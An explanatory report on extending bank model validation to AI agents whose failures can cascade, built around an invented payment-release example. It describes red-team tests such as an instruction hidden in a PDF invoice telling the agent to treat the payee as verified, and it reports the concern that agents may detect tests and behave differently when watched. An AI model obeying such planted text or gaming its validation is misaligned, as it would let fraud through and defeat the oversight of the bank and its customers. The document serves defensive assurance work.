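# Assurance for autonomous AI decision systems whose failures can cascade: how far bank model validation reaches

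## How banks validate models, and what changes when a system acts on its own

Assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use. Banks do this for their statistical models through model risk management. They list the models they use to make decisions, test and approve them, monitor them, and limit how staff may use them. This is probably the most developed routine of its kind. Banks are now adding AI agents, which choose and carry out actions themselves. Some of these agents act on the output of other agents, so one agent's mistake can cause further mistakes. Regulators, engineers and researchers disagree about how much of the banks' routine can be applied to such agents, and about what should be used where it can't.

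### What a model does in a bank

A credit score is the simplest example. The bank has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and of whether they later defaulted. A statistician uses these records to fit a formula that estimates the probability of default from a borrower's characteristics. The most common version, logistic regression, multiplies each characteristic x by a weight w and adds the results to a constant w₀. The total is z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the estimated probability of default over the next twelve months is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An applicant whose total is −3.2 has an estimated 4% chance of defaulting. The familiar three-digit score is the same estimate on another scale.

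The formula produces only the number, and people at the bank decide how to use it. For example, they might lend to applicants below 5%, refuse those above 10%, and send everyone in between to a loan officer.

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions that rest on such numbers. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, shaped American practice for fifteen years. It traces model risk to two sources. The model may be wrong, for example because the developers drew their sample from boom years or a data feed mixes up monthly and annual income. The bank may also misuse a sound model, for instance by applying a score built on salaried mortgage borrowers to small-business owners. Misuse is easy to underrate because the formula stays the same when someone applies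 it to the wrong people.

### The validation cycle

Validation is an independent assessment of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. It starts with conceptual soundness, as people who did not build the model review its design, its data and the developers' own tests, and ask whether the choices make sense. In the credit score, a weight of 0.7 on missed payments means that each missed payment doubles the odds of default, so one more would move the 4% applicant to nearly 8%. A validator can ask whether actual defaults fit that pattern, whether this year's applicants resemble the people in the sample, and what the formula yields for an applicant with no income. Large swings in the output after small changes in the input suggest an unstable model.

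Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened. In its best-known form, the back-test, the bank takes a period that the developers did not use to build the model and checks the forecasts against the results over the same horizon. For example, a bank might sort 3,500 hypothetical loans by estimated probability of default, wait twelve months, and compare the estimates with the actual defaults.

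| Estimated probability of default | Loans | Defaults expected | Range expected 19 times in 20 | Defaults that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 11 to 29 | 17 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 28 to 52 | 58 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 37 to 63 | 61 |

The range comes from the binomial distribution. With n loans and probability p, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is √(np(1−p)), which is 6.2 in the middle row, and the range extends about two standard deviations either side of the expected number. The 58 defaults in that row are nearly three standard deviations above the expected number, so the model fails there. It still ranks borrowers correctly, because the actual default rates (0.9%, 5.8% and 12.2%) rise with the estimates. A bank could still use the model if it only wants to know whom to refuse first, but a bank that uses it to set interest rates is undercharging the middle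 group. The Federal Reserve and OCC had this difference between ranking and absolute accuracy in mind when they told banks to run several tests, since each test has its own weaknesses.

The range also assumes that defaults are independent of one another, which matters a good deal for connected systems. If any two defaults have a correlation of ρ, the variance for n loans grows by a factor of 1 + (n−1)ρ. With 1,000 loans and a correlation of 0.01, that factor is about 11, and the range in the middle row widens from 28–52 to roughly 0–80. Fifty-eight defaults would then be no evidence against the model. Correlated failures make bad years more common and make it harder to tell from one year's results whether the model was good. Under the 2011 guidance, banks check both how many days trading losses exceed the forecast and whether those days cluster.

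After approving a model, a bank keeps monitoring it to check that it still works as products, customers and markets change. The bank checks whether the data feed is complete and whether anyone has altered the code, and it compares the model with an alternative. The outcome of a twelve-month forecast isn't known for a year, so banks also watch early signs such as first missed payments. They track overrides too, because if loan officers keep setting the score aside and turn out to be right, the model probably needs rebuilding.

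A large bank cannot give every model the same attention, so it keeps an inventory of its models and sorts them into tiers by materiality. Materiality depends on exposure (how much business relies on the output) and purpose (what the bank uses the model for). A scoring model used for a $20 billion mortgage book gets a full validation, while the bank may do little more with a model of branch footfall than list it in the inventory and watch for changes in its use.

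Validation depends on what bankers call effective challenge, which is criticism of a model by people with the skill, independence and standing to get it changed. The validator who finds the 58 defaults must be able to stop the bank from pricing loans with that model, even if the department that earns money from it objects. In 2011 the two agencies warned about leaving this criticism to a model's users, who seldom complain about an error that works in their favour.

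### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Bankers call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The OCC had issued guidance on validation in 2000, and the 2011 text extended it to development, use and governance. According to the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the guidance applied to every banking organization the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to size and complexity. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the text in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

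On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the validation cycle and effective challenge but has a narrower scope and less force.

The agencies now define a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach that applies statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The word "complex" is new, and the agencies also exclude simple spreadsheet-style arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in total assets, though a smaller bank with many or complicated models may still need it. They have dropped the instruction to review each model at least once a year, and the timing of validation now varies with the model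 and its use.

The guidance is also explicitly non-enforceable, so supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. According to a footnote, the agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

Two other passages bear directly on agents. The first concerns aggregate risk. The agencies consider it sound practice to assess models together as well as individually, because aggregate risk reflects "interactions and dependencies among models" and also shared assumptions, data or methods that could adversely affect several models at once. That sentence is almost unchanged from the 2011 guidance. In the testing section of that guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC also told banks to evaluate how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs. The new guidance omits this instruction,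 which gave banks a specific way to apply the principle.

The other passage, a footnote on scope, excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI because the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls for these systems through their general risk management. The guidance still covers other AI models, which produces some odd results. For example, it covers a fraud score from a conventional machine-learning model, but not the same score put to the same use if an agent produced it.

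In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request creates no rules; the agencies collect comments and then decide whether to act. They do not seem to have issued it. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which runs to 13 November, lists a call for comments on banks' dealings with third parties but not the promised request. In early December the FDIC issued its own request, which mentions agentic AI, but it concerns how the FDIC examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

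Supervisors have meanwhile begun to address agents. Sources told Reuters in June that examiners were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, as reported in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), they were asking banks what limits they place on agents, who approves and monitors the actions, and how the bank would shut an agent down. In November the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems. In practice, model risk management is already the starting point for agents, even though the official guidance excludes them.

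### What an agent changes

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps, with little or no human approval of each. Card issuers have long blocked suspicious purchases automatically, and many lenders approve loans automatically when a score passes a cut-off, but in both cases staff decided beforehand what would follow from each score. An agent can choose to look up a customer's history, send a query, or try a second tool when the first one fails, and it decides when it has enough information to act.

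This makes outcomes analysis harder. A bank can check a default estimate a year later against whether the borrower defaulted. An agent takes a series of actions, which may differ between two runs of the same request. Small error rates also compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps fail independently and no mistake is corrected, a twenty-step task succeeds only 82% of the time. A real agent may do better because it can detect and correct its own errors, or worse because an early misreading can affect every later step. Testing steps individually is therefore not enough to establish how reliably the agent completes the whole task.

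Monitoring also loses the information that overrides provide when a loan officer disagrees with a model's score. If an agent acts without approval, nobody is there to disagree, so the bank learns of a bad decision from its consequences.

A back-test runs a model on past data, which does not change in response to the model's outputs. This is a tolerable simplification for a credit score, since a borrower's income last March does not depend on what the formula yields today. But an agent's actions change what customers and other systems do next, sometimes within seconds, and a back-test omits these reactions even though they become the agent's next input.

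### Cascades and common causes

When several systems fail on the same day, the explanation may be a cascade or a common cause. In a cascade, a failure in one component causes failures in others, which may cause more. For example, a falling tree can cut one power line and overload the next. In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once because they share a fault or a dependency, and none of them brought down another. This happens when a heatwave makes every power line in a region sag.

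Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave examples of both a common cause and a cascade in a speech in November 2026, though he did not use these terms. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, he warned that reliance on AI models in trading could produce herd-like behaviour. If the models sell together because they share data or design, and not because one prompted the others, the herd has a common cause. He also warned that fast agents acting for depositors could speed up a bank run. A run has the structure of a cascade because each withdrawal weakens the bank and gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave.

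Cascades and common-cause failures need different remedies. A limit or delay on the link between two components can stop a cascade but does nothing about a fault that both already contain. Buying the components from different suppliers helps against a shared fault but does little to stop one component's bad output from misleading the other. The sentence on aggregate risk in SR 26-2 covers both mechanisms, since it refers to dependencies among models and to common assumptions, data or methods, but the agencies do not set out separate methods for each. An incident can also combine the two. A faulty update at one vendor may corrupt the scores at fifty banks in the same minute, which is a common cause, and the errors may then spread from system to system inside each bank.

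### A payment, a score and a cash balance

In an invented example, a bank sends 10,000 customer payments a day, worth $200 million in total. A payment-release agent decides whether each one goes out, using a fraud score between 0 and 100 from an agent run by an outside vendor. It releases payments that score below 30, holds those above 70, and investigates the rest by checking records or writing to the customer. A third system, the bank's liquidity agent, monitors the releases. It must keep enough money in the bank's account at the central bank to cover the day's payments, and lend out what is left overnight. The example is plausible, since payment agents and systems that release fraud holds are among the uses likely to get closer attention from OCC examiners, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary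 for clients.

One morning the vendor updates its agent, and ordinary payments to new payees start to score 75 instead of 20. The release agent, following its thresholds, holds half of the day's payments. Only $100 million goes out instead of the expected $200 million, so the liquidity agent lends the difference. Late in the afternoon the bank's staff notice the backlog and release the held payments by hand, but the $100 million needed to cover them is lent out until morning. The bank has to borrow at short notice or delay its customers' payments, and some of the companies waiting for that money have payments of their own to make.

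Meanwhile, customers whose payments are stuck send them again, the vendor's agent treats the repeats as a sign of fraud, and the scores climb further. If the update had pushed scores down instead, the damage would have come faster, because the release agent would have sent out stolen money that the bank might never get back.

Suppose the bank had asked a competent validator, before any of this, to assess only the release agent. The validator could read the agent's instructions and permissions, replay last quarter's payments with the scores recorded at the time, and count the frauds it released and the legitimate payments it held. They could feed it missing scores, or scores of exactly 30, and see whether it behaves sensibly. They could also check whether its investigations reach the right answer and whether it ever exceeds its authority. If the agent were careless or easy to fool, these checks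 would reveal much of the problem.

On the morning of the update, though, the release agent is doing what it did in the tests. The replay used scores from the old version of the vendor's agent. The validator may have had little chance to look inside either version, because vendors often withhold code, data and methods, as the Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge. The customers in the replay are recorded and do not resend their payments, so the loop that drives the scores up never forms. The validator has no reason to mention the overnight loan in the report, since another agent makes it and another team owns it. The report also would not show whether the vendor's agent and the release agent run on the same underlying AI model. A shared model would matter because the bank counts on the investigations as a second check. If each agent misses 2% of forged invoices, 4 in 10,000 get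 past both when their mistakes are independent, but 200 do when they always make the same mistakes.

Bank practice is only partly to blame for this. A validator who followed the 2011 instruction to trace a model's effect on other models would have talked to the team behind the liquidity agent, and might well have asked what happens on a day when half the payments are late. Continuous monitoring of the score distribution should have caught the jump from 20 to 75 within minutes, if somebody had set an alarm for it. Much depends on where the bank draws the boundary of what it validates, but it cannot extend that boundary at will, because the vendor's agent and the payment recipients' systems belong to other companies.

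Specialists propose four ways to deal with what this validator misses. Some would extend bank practice by entering agents in the inventory, tiering them by what they can do, and validating and monitoring them much as banks do with models. Others would borrow from safety engineering, which is used for aircraft and nuclear plants, and have the bank make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the release agent is safe enough for its job. A third group would test all three agents running together under severe conditions, because they doubt that separate checks can show how a failure spreads. A fourth would prevent certain failures by design, for example with a fixed cap on overnight lending that the liquidity agent cannot override.

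## The view that bank model risk management can be extended to agents

A bank that sets up a separate process for AI agents must decide which process each new tool belongs to. People who would rather extend model risk management expect these decisions to go wrong, because the department that buys a tool has a reason to choose the process with lighter checks, and a tool that fits neither definition may get no checks. With one inventory and one governance structure, the bank only has to assess how much harm each tool could do.

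Simpler tools already raise this problem. K-means clustering, which sorts customers into groups by similarity, may not count as a model, yet it can do real damage when a bank uses it to rate how risky its customers are. IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management* gives this example in its account of the OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners, in which the agency wanted controls to match a method's complexity whether or not the method met the definition of a model. The OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026 when it adopted SR 26-2, under which much again depends on definitions.

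The extenders also argue that the principles of bank practice never depended on the type of model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC named two sources of model risk, errors in the model and misuse of it, and both apply to the payment-release agent. The agent can misread an invoice, and the bank can let it handle a kind of payment that nobody tested. An agent also needs effective challenge as much as a credit score does. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, call bank practice the most mature version of a discipline that applies wherever an organization lets models make consequential decisions. They work at the Federal Reserve but write only for themselves, and they are also among the view's most careful critics.

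The American Bankers Association made a version of this argument to the White House in October 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). The association wrote that examiners already supervise banks' use of any technology, and gave model risk guidance as an example. It also asked the agencies to update that guidance, and Congress to avoid duplicating existing rules. The association isn't neutral, since its members would bear the cost of a separate regime, but the point about gaps doesn't depend on its support.

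### What the OCC tells its examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 4 November 2026) comes closest to an official version of this view. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, and the bulletin introduces a framework that examiners may use to review a bank's generative systems and agents. The OCC tells examiners to ask how AI changes the risks a bank already manages, rather than treat it as a separate risk category, and to expect stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

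The framework has sixteen components under six pillars:

- purpose, meaning what the agent may do;
- risk, meaning what happens if its output or action is wrong;
- control, meaning what prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions;
- oversight, meaning who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it;
- resilience, meaning how the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures;
- assurance, meaning the evidence that the controls still work.

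Model risk management is one of the components under control, and testing is one of those under assurance.

Examiners can also sort a bank's uses of AI into four tiers. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a client note from the law firm Steptoe, lists seven factors for choosing the tier: the consequences of the decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and where the system comes from. *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, includes the OCC's examples.

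| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some autonomy; hard to reverse; high impact | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly under human monitoring, or weighs heavily in a decision | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries for credit memos, agent-assisted research |
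| 4, low | No direct action and no exposure of customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools, general questions from staff |

The payment-release agent clearly belongs in Tier 1. The vendor's fraud-scoring agent is harder to classify. It moves no money itself, so an examiner might place it in Tier 2 as an important input to someone else's decision, even though its faulty update caused the chain of failures in the example. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC mentions interdependencies among the things a bank could consider when it classifies a use, but they are not among the seven factors for tiering. The OCC also says it does not require banks to aggregate their AI risk. This seems at odds with SR 26-2, in which the OCC and two other agencies call it sound practice to assess models together.

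The OCC says that certain principles of model risk management may be instructive for agents. It leaves banks to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to how quickly a system changes, how much its outputs vary, and how far it relies on outside models. Steptoe notes that a single validation at launch may not be enough, because a vendor can alter the model or someone can rewrite the prompt. The National Law Review reports that the OCC mentions adversarial tests and "LLM-as-a-judge" tests, in which one language model grades the output of another.

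The framework does not bind banks. The OCC writes mostly about what a bank "may" or "could" do, and it does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Crowell & Moring add that departing from it is not enough to justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism in an examination. Under rules that took effect on 2 November, the OCC and FDIC can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets their criteria for material financial risk. The framework still gives banks a good idea of what examiners will ask.

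Supervisors abroad have drawn the boundaries differently. The UK's SS1/23, in force since May 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital, includes qualitative outputs in its definition of a model, so the definition can cover an agent's judgment about a payment. Canada's E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks and includes AI methods in its definition. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on separate AI risk guidelines that explicitly cover agents. As in existing bank practice, firms would still keep an inventory, assess how material each use is, and apply controls from development to retirement.

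### Validating the payment-release agent

Extending model risk management to agents starts with the inventory. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a note on contracts with AI vendors, quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state an agent's boundaries "in terms that can be tested". An entry that reads "investigates suspicious payments" fails this standard because no action would clearly breach it. A better entry would list what the agent may do, such as release payments of up to $250,000, read account histories and write to customers. It would also list what the agent may not do, such as change a payee's details or release anything without a fraud score, and would state that larger payments must go to a person. The entry would name the agent's owner, the provider of the underlying model and the fallback if the agent is switched off. It would also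 record that the agent depends on the vendor's fraud score and that the liquidity agent relies on the payments this agent releases.

It is hard to name one owner for an agent. A commentator in American Banker points out that SR 11-7 was built around individual models, with named people accountable for each, and asks whose name should go on the examination finding when an agent causes harm. The release agent combines a model from one company, a score from another, instructions from the payments team and tools that the technology department maintains. An extender would make one executive answerable for the use of the agent as a whole, whoever supplied the parts.

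Nagaraj and Lee would sort the entries into tiers by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius. They measure autonomy by the number of steps an agent takes between human checks. Blast radius means the accounts, records, systems or money that one wrong action can reach. They also count dormant permissions, which the agent never needs in its ordinary work, because an attacker may use them.

The review of conceptual soundness becomes a review of the agent's architecture, meaning what it can access and where it must stop. Outcomes analysis has to cover whole sequences of actions. The validator might run the agent on 500 past cases in a sandbox (a copy of the bank's systems where no money moves) and grade both the decision and the steps that led to it. An agent that releases a genuine payment without checking the payee's account has made the right decision, but the same shortcut would let a forged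 invoice through. If the agent asks the customer a question that nobody asked in the original case, someone has to simulate the answer, so the test result depends partly on how realistic the simulation is.

The validator must also run each case several times. If the agent releases a certain forged invoice in one run out of five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the fault. Five runs still miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

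For agents, effective challenge largely means red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. They could hide an instruction in a PDF invoice telling the agent to treat the payee as verified, forge a customer's reply, or split one large payment into many small ones. Nagaraj and Lee advise testers to look for cheap attacks that combine several weaknesses. In their model, a moderate campaign across several fronts does the most damage for its cost, more than the most extreme attack on any single front. Like the validator of a credit model, the red team also needs the authority to stop the launch.

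Finally, the bank has to validate again when something changes. Nagaraj and Lee would re-validate whenever the underlying model has a new version, and they would put prompts, tool definitions and reference documents under version control because a change to any of them can alter the agent's behaviour. If the contract had required advance notice of the vendor's update, the bank could have run the new version on the previous week's payments and seen ordinary ones score 75. A full validation for every update would be too slow if updates arrive every few weeks, so a bank would probably need a standard set of automated tests for small changes and a fuller review for large ones. The bank also has to know that a change has happened, which may be difficult if the vendor builds its product on another company's model. According to the National Law Review, the bank may have no contract with that company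 and no way to see what it does.

Monitoring has to track the agent's actions, because an agent can do harm while running normally in a technical sense. The OCC recognizes this risk, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. For example, an alarm for system outages would not have gone off on the morning of the vendor's update.

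### How reliable agents are across repeated runs

Validators who want to measure this can use the twelve measures for agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton researchers based them on four questions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields: whether the agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes in its conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are.

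Outcome consistency is the simplest of the measures. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, it scores (2p − 1)² on that task, and the researchers average the scores over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the researchers want to measure repeatability separately from ability. This separation makes sense for a bank, because if the release agent always mishandles invoices in a certain format, the validator can find that out and send those invoices to staff. Occasional failures on ordinary invoices are much harder to isolate.

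Other measures compare an agent's actions, and the time and money it uses, from run to run. The researchers measured robustness by dividing the success rate under altered conditions by the normal success rate. To alter the conditions, they rephrased the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked each agent how confident it was. They then checked whether, for example, tasks it rated at 80% succeeded about 80% of the time (calibration), and whether it was more confident on tasks it got right than on those it got wrong (discrimination). For safety, they used a language model to check the records of each run for violations such as an unauthorized change to a booking.

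Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, so the newest ones are missing. GAIA consists of research tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and the researchers used the 165 tasks in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

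Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, even though the models became much more accurate. It rose moderately in customer service and barely on the research tasks. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had improved only in customer service, so on the research tasks an agent's confidence was still a poor guide to which answers needed checking. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation across all models was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund.

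These results partly support the case for extending model risk management to agents, because they show that validators can measure the relevant properties with fairly ordinary methods. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization set minimum scores before it moves an agent from a pilot into production, and demand more reliability as autonomy increases, as banks already do when they tier models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, has been working on a reliability standard for agents since 2025. But a bank could not simply adopt the published scores, because none of the tasks involved releasing payments, the researchers left out deliberate attacks, and they tested each benchmark with only one way of connecting the model to its tools. The finding about larger models also gives a bank good reason to re-validate after an upgrade, because a more capable model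 may be less consistent than the one it replaces.

### What carries over, and a formula for expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee go through bank practice item by item and judge how much of it transfers to agents. These are their main verdicts:

| Bank practice | Counterpart for agents | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence (the business, an independent risk team, internal audit) | The same three lines | Yes |
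| Model inventory | Register tiered by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius | Yes |
| Review of conceptual soundness | Review of architecture and containment | Yes |
| Effective challenge | Independent red-teaming | Partly, because attackers adapt |
| Ongoing monitoring | Activity records and checks for new model versions | Partly, because past behaviour is a weaker guide |
| Expected-loss formula | Expected-harm formula | In structure only, because its factors rise together |
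| Diversification | Spreading work over many agents | No, if the agents share a model |
| Capital | Limits, human review and other containment | No |

Organizational practices carry over almost intact, and the trouble starts with the calculations. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose in a default, and the amount the borrower would owe at that point. Nagaraj and Lee propose a counterpart for agents:

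EH ≈ PHA × SGH × BR

EH is expected harm, PHA is the probability of a harmful action, SGH is severity given harm, and BR is blast radius. If an agent has the same small chance h of a harmful action at each of T steps, then

PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.001, PHA is 4.9% over 50 steps and 9.5% over 100. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly" when h is small, but their formula gives slightly less than double. The expected number of harmful actions does double, from 0.05 to 0.10, but some of the longer tasks contain two and count only once. The probability could grow faster than the number of steps if h rose during a task, for instance because an early misreading led to later mistakes, but the formula holds h constant. The advice to limit the steps between human checks still holds.

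Severity depends on how much the bank can undo. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the size of the harm by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the probability that the bank detects the harmful action in time multiplied by the probability that it then puts it right. Suppose the release agent takes 50 steps to investigate a $20,000 payment, a harmful action would lose all of it, and the bank has a 60% chance of noticing in time and then a 50% chance of getting the money back. ψ is then 0.3, and the expected harm is 0.049 × 0.7 × $20,000, or about $690 per investigation. If the agent could release 100 such payments with one action, the expected harm would be about $69,000. The agent is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the bank allows it to do. This is probably the formula's most useful feature for a validator, who can check permissions more easily than estimate h.

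Multiplying averages can badly understate the harm, though, because an attack tends to worsen all three factors at once. Imagine that criminals target 3% of investigations:

| | Chance of a harmful action | Share of the money lost | Money within reach | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investigation (97%) | 4% | 60% | $20,000 | $480 |
| Investigation under attack (3%) | 50% | 100% | $200,000 | $100,000 |

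The true average is about $3,500 per investigation. A bank that averaged each column separately and multiplied the three results would get about $840. In Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, the true expected harm is 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occur in only 3% of episodes but account for 98% of the worst 1%. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures don't describe any real agent. A bank's own estimates would also be unreliable, because harmful actions are rare and attackers try to make past frequencies useless.

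### Three objections and the extenders' replies

Nagaraj and Lee first object that an agent produces actions, while a credit model produces estimates. A wrong estimate usually takes time to cause a loss, and somebody may notice the error first. A wrong payment takes effect at once, so the validator needs to measure consequences, and accuracy matters only as far as it affects them. Extenders can reply that bank practice has covered the use of a model as well as its accuracy since 2011, and that automatic card blocking also takes effect immediately. The OCC's tiers already put consequences ahead of technical sophistication. This reply is good where the consequence is easy to observe, as when the agent pays a thief. It is weaker for the 5,000 payments held on the morning of the update, because the harm depended largely on what the liquidity agent did next.

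Their second objection is that criminals study a bank's controls and look for ways around them, so last year's attacks are a poor guide to next year's. The economic conditions that affect a loan portfolio can worsen, but they don't change in order to evade the bank's controls. Fraud models, however, have always faced opponents who adapt, and banks cope by monitoring the models closely and rebuilding them often. Red-teaming adds a search for attacks that nobody has tried yet. Nagaraj and Lee also warn that an agent may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so that it passes validation and fails in use. They see no parallel to this in banking. They recommend secret test cases that closely resemble real work. A bank could also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on live payments. Effective challenge depends on the validator seeing what the agent will do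 later, and neither measure guarantees that.

The last objection is about capital, the money a bank holds to absorb losses beyond those it expects. Capital works for loans because the losses are in dollars, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever it arises, and money can replace what was lost. But an agent might pay a thief, leak customer records and break a sanctions rule in one afternoon. These harms have no agreed conversion rate, and no reserve can make leaked records secret again. Nagaraj and Lee would replace the capital calculation with a decision about containment, meaning how much human review, reversibility and restriction of permissions the bank needs. They conclude that only prevention works for irreversible harm.

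Supporters of this view can answer that model risk management has always relied more on testing models and limiting their use than on capital. The OCC already mentions narrow permissions, rate limits and kill switches. Much of the harm from a payment agent is also financial, and a bank can reimburse a customer whose money was stolen. But supporters have no way to determine how much containment is enough. Banks size capital for loans to cover losses up to the 99.9th percentile, and no comparable standard exists for human review. Nagaraj and Lee would have each department set the limit for its own kind of harm, with finance responsible for money and the privacy office for data, and leave trade-offs between kinds of harm to the board or a senior risk committee. To set those limits, the departments would still need estimates that nobody can yet make with much confidence.

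Nagaraj and Lee endorse model risk management as the template for a single firm's agents, but call it "the wrong level of analysis" for the risks that arise when many agents share a model and act on one another. The payments example shows that this difficulty can arise even inside one bank. All three agents could have complete inventory entries and pass every test described above even if nobody had held back half of a day's payments to see how much the liquidity agent lends. SR 26-2's principle on aggregate risk would support such a test for conventional models, but the OCC's disclaimer about aggregation gives an examiner little reason to ask for one for agents.

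## The view that agents need the methods of safety engineering

On the morning of the vendor's update, the bank ran short of cash even though the release agent and the liquidity agent both worked as designed. Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants have long studied accidents like this, in which no part fails but the parts together cause a loss. They start from the loss and work out how the system could produce it, whereas a bank validator assesses how well a model performs.

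These engineers would describe an agent as a controller, which observes a process, keeps an estimate of its state, and acts to change it, as an autopilot does with an aircraft. Whether an action is safe depends on the circumstances. An agent can safely release a $50,000 payment once the customer has confirmed it, but doing so even a minute earlier could be disastrous. An overall accuracy figure averages over circumstances, so it can hide the few in which the agent must never act. On this view, the bank mainly needs to know which actions are unsafe in which circumstances, and what would prevent them.

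At least one large bank already puts the question in similar terms. JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities), calls it central to ask "what action is permitted, under what circumstances, under whose authority". The bank would still build on its existing risk frameworks, so in practice this view overlaps with the view that banks can extend model risk management.

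A reliable component can still be unsafe. A presentation from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, gives the example of a spacecraft whose software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the error to the landing legs, which vibrated as they unfolded and set off the touchdown signal. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in 1999.

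Agents seem to fail in comparable ways. In *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026) conclude that many serious agent failures are failures of process, such as a skipped approval. They approach the subject from model risk, which Sudjianto used to run at Wells Fargo. According to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), studies of deployed agents trace the critical failures to how the steps of a workflow connect. Both works propose tools for this problem, so their authors have a reason to stress it.

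### STPA on the payment-release agent

The best-known method for such accidents is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Older techniques, such as fault trees, look for broken parts that could lead to an accident. *STPA Primer* explains that STPA also covers accidents caused by design flaws or by unsafe interactions among parts that have not failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps, and the payment example is small enough to go through all of them.

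The analysts first list the losses that the bank wants to prevent. Three will do here: criminals steal money, customers suffer because their payments are late, and the bank runs short of cash for its own obligations. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough:

- H1: a payment goes out that the customer did not authorize;
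- H2: a legitimate payment is still on hold when it falls due;
- H3: the bank has lent out money that the day's payments still need.

Each hazard implies a constraint that forbids it. For H3, the constraint is that the bank must not lend out money that held payments may still need that day.

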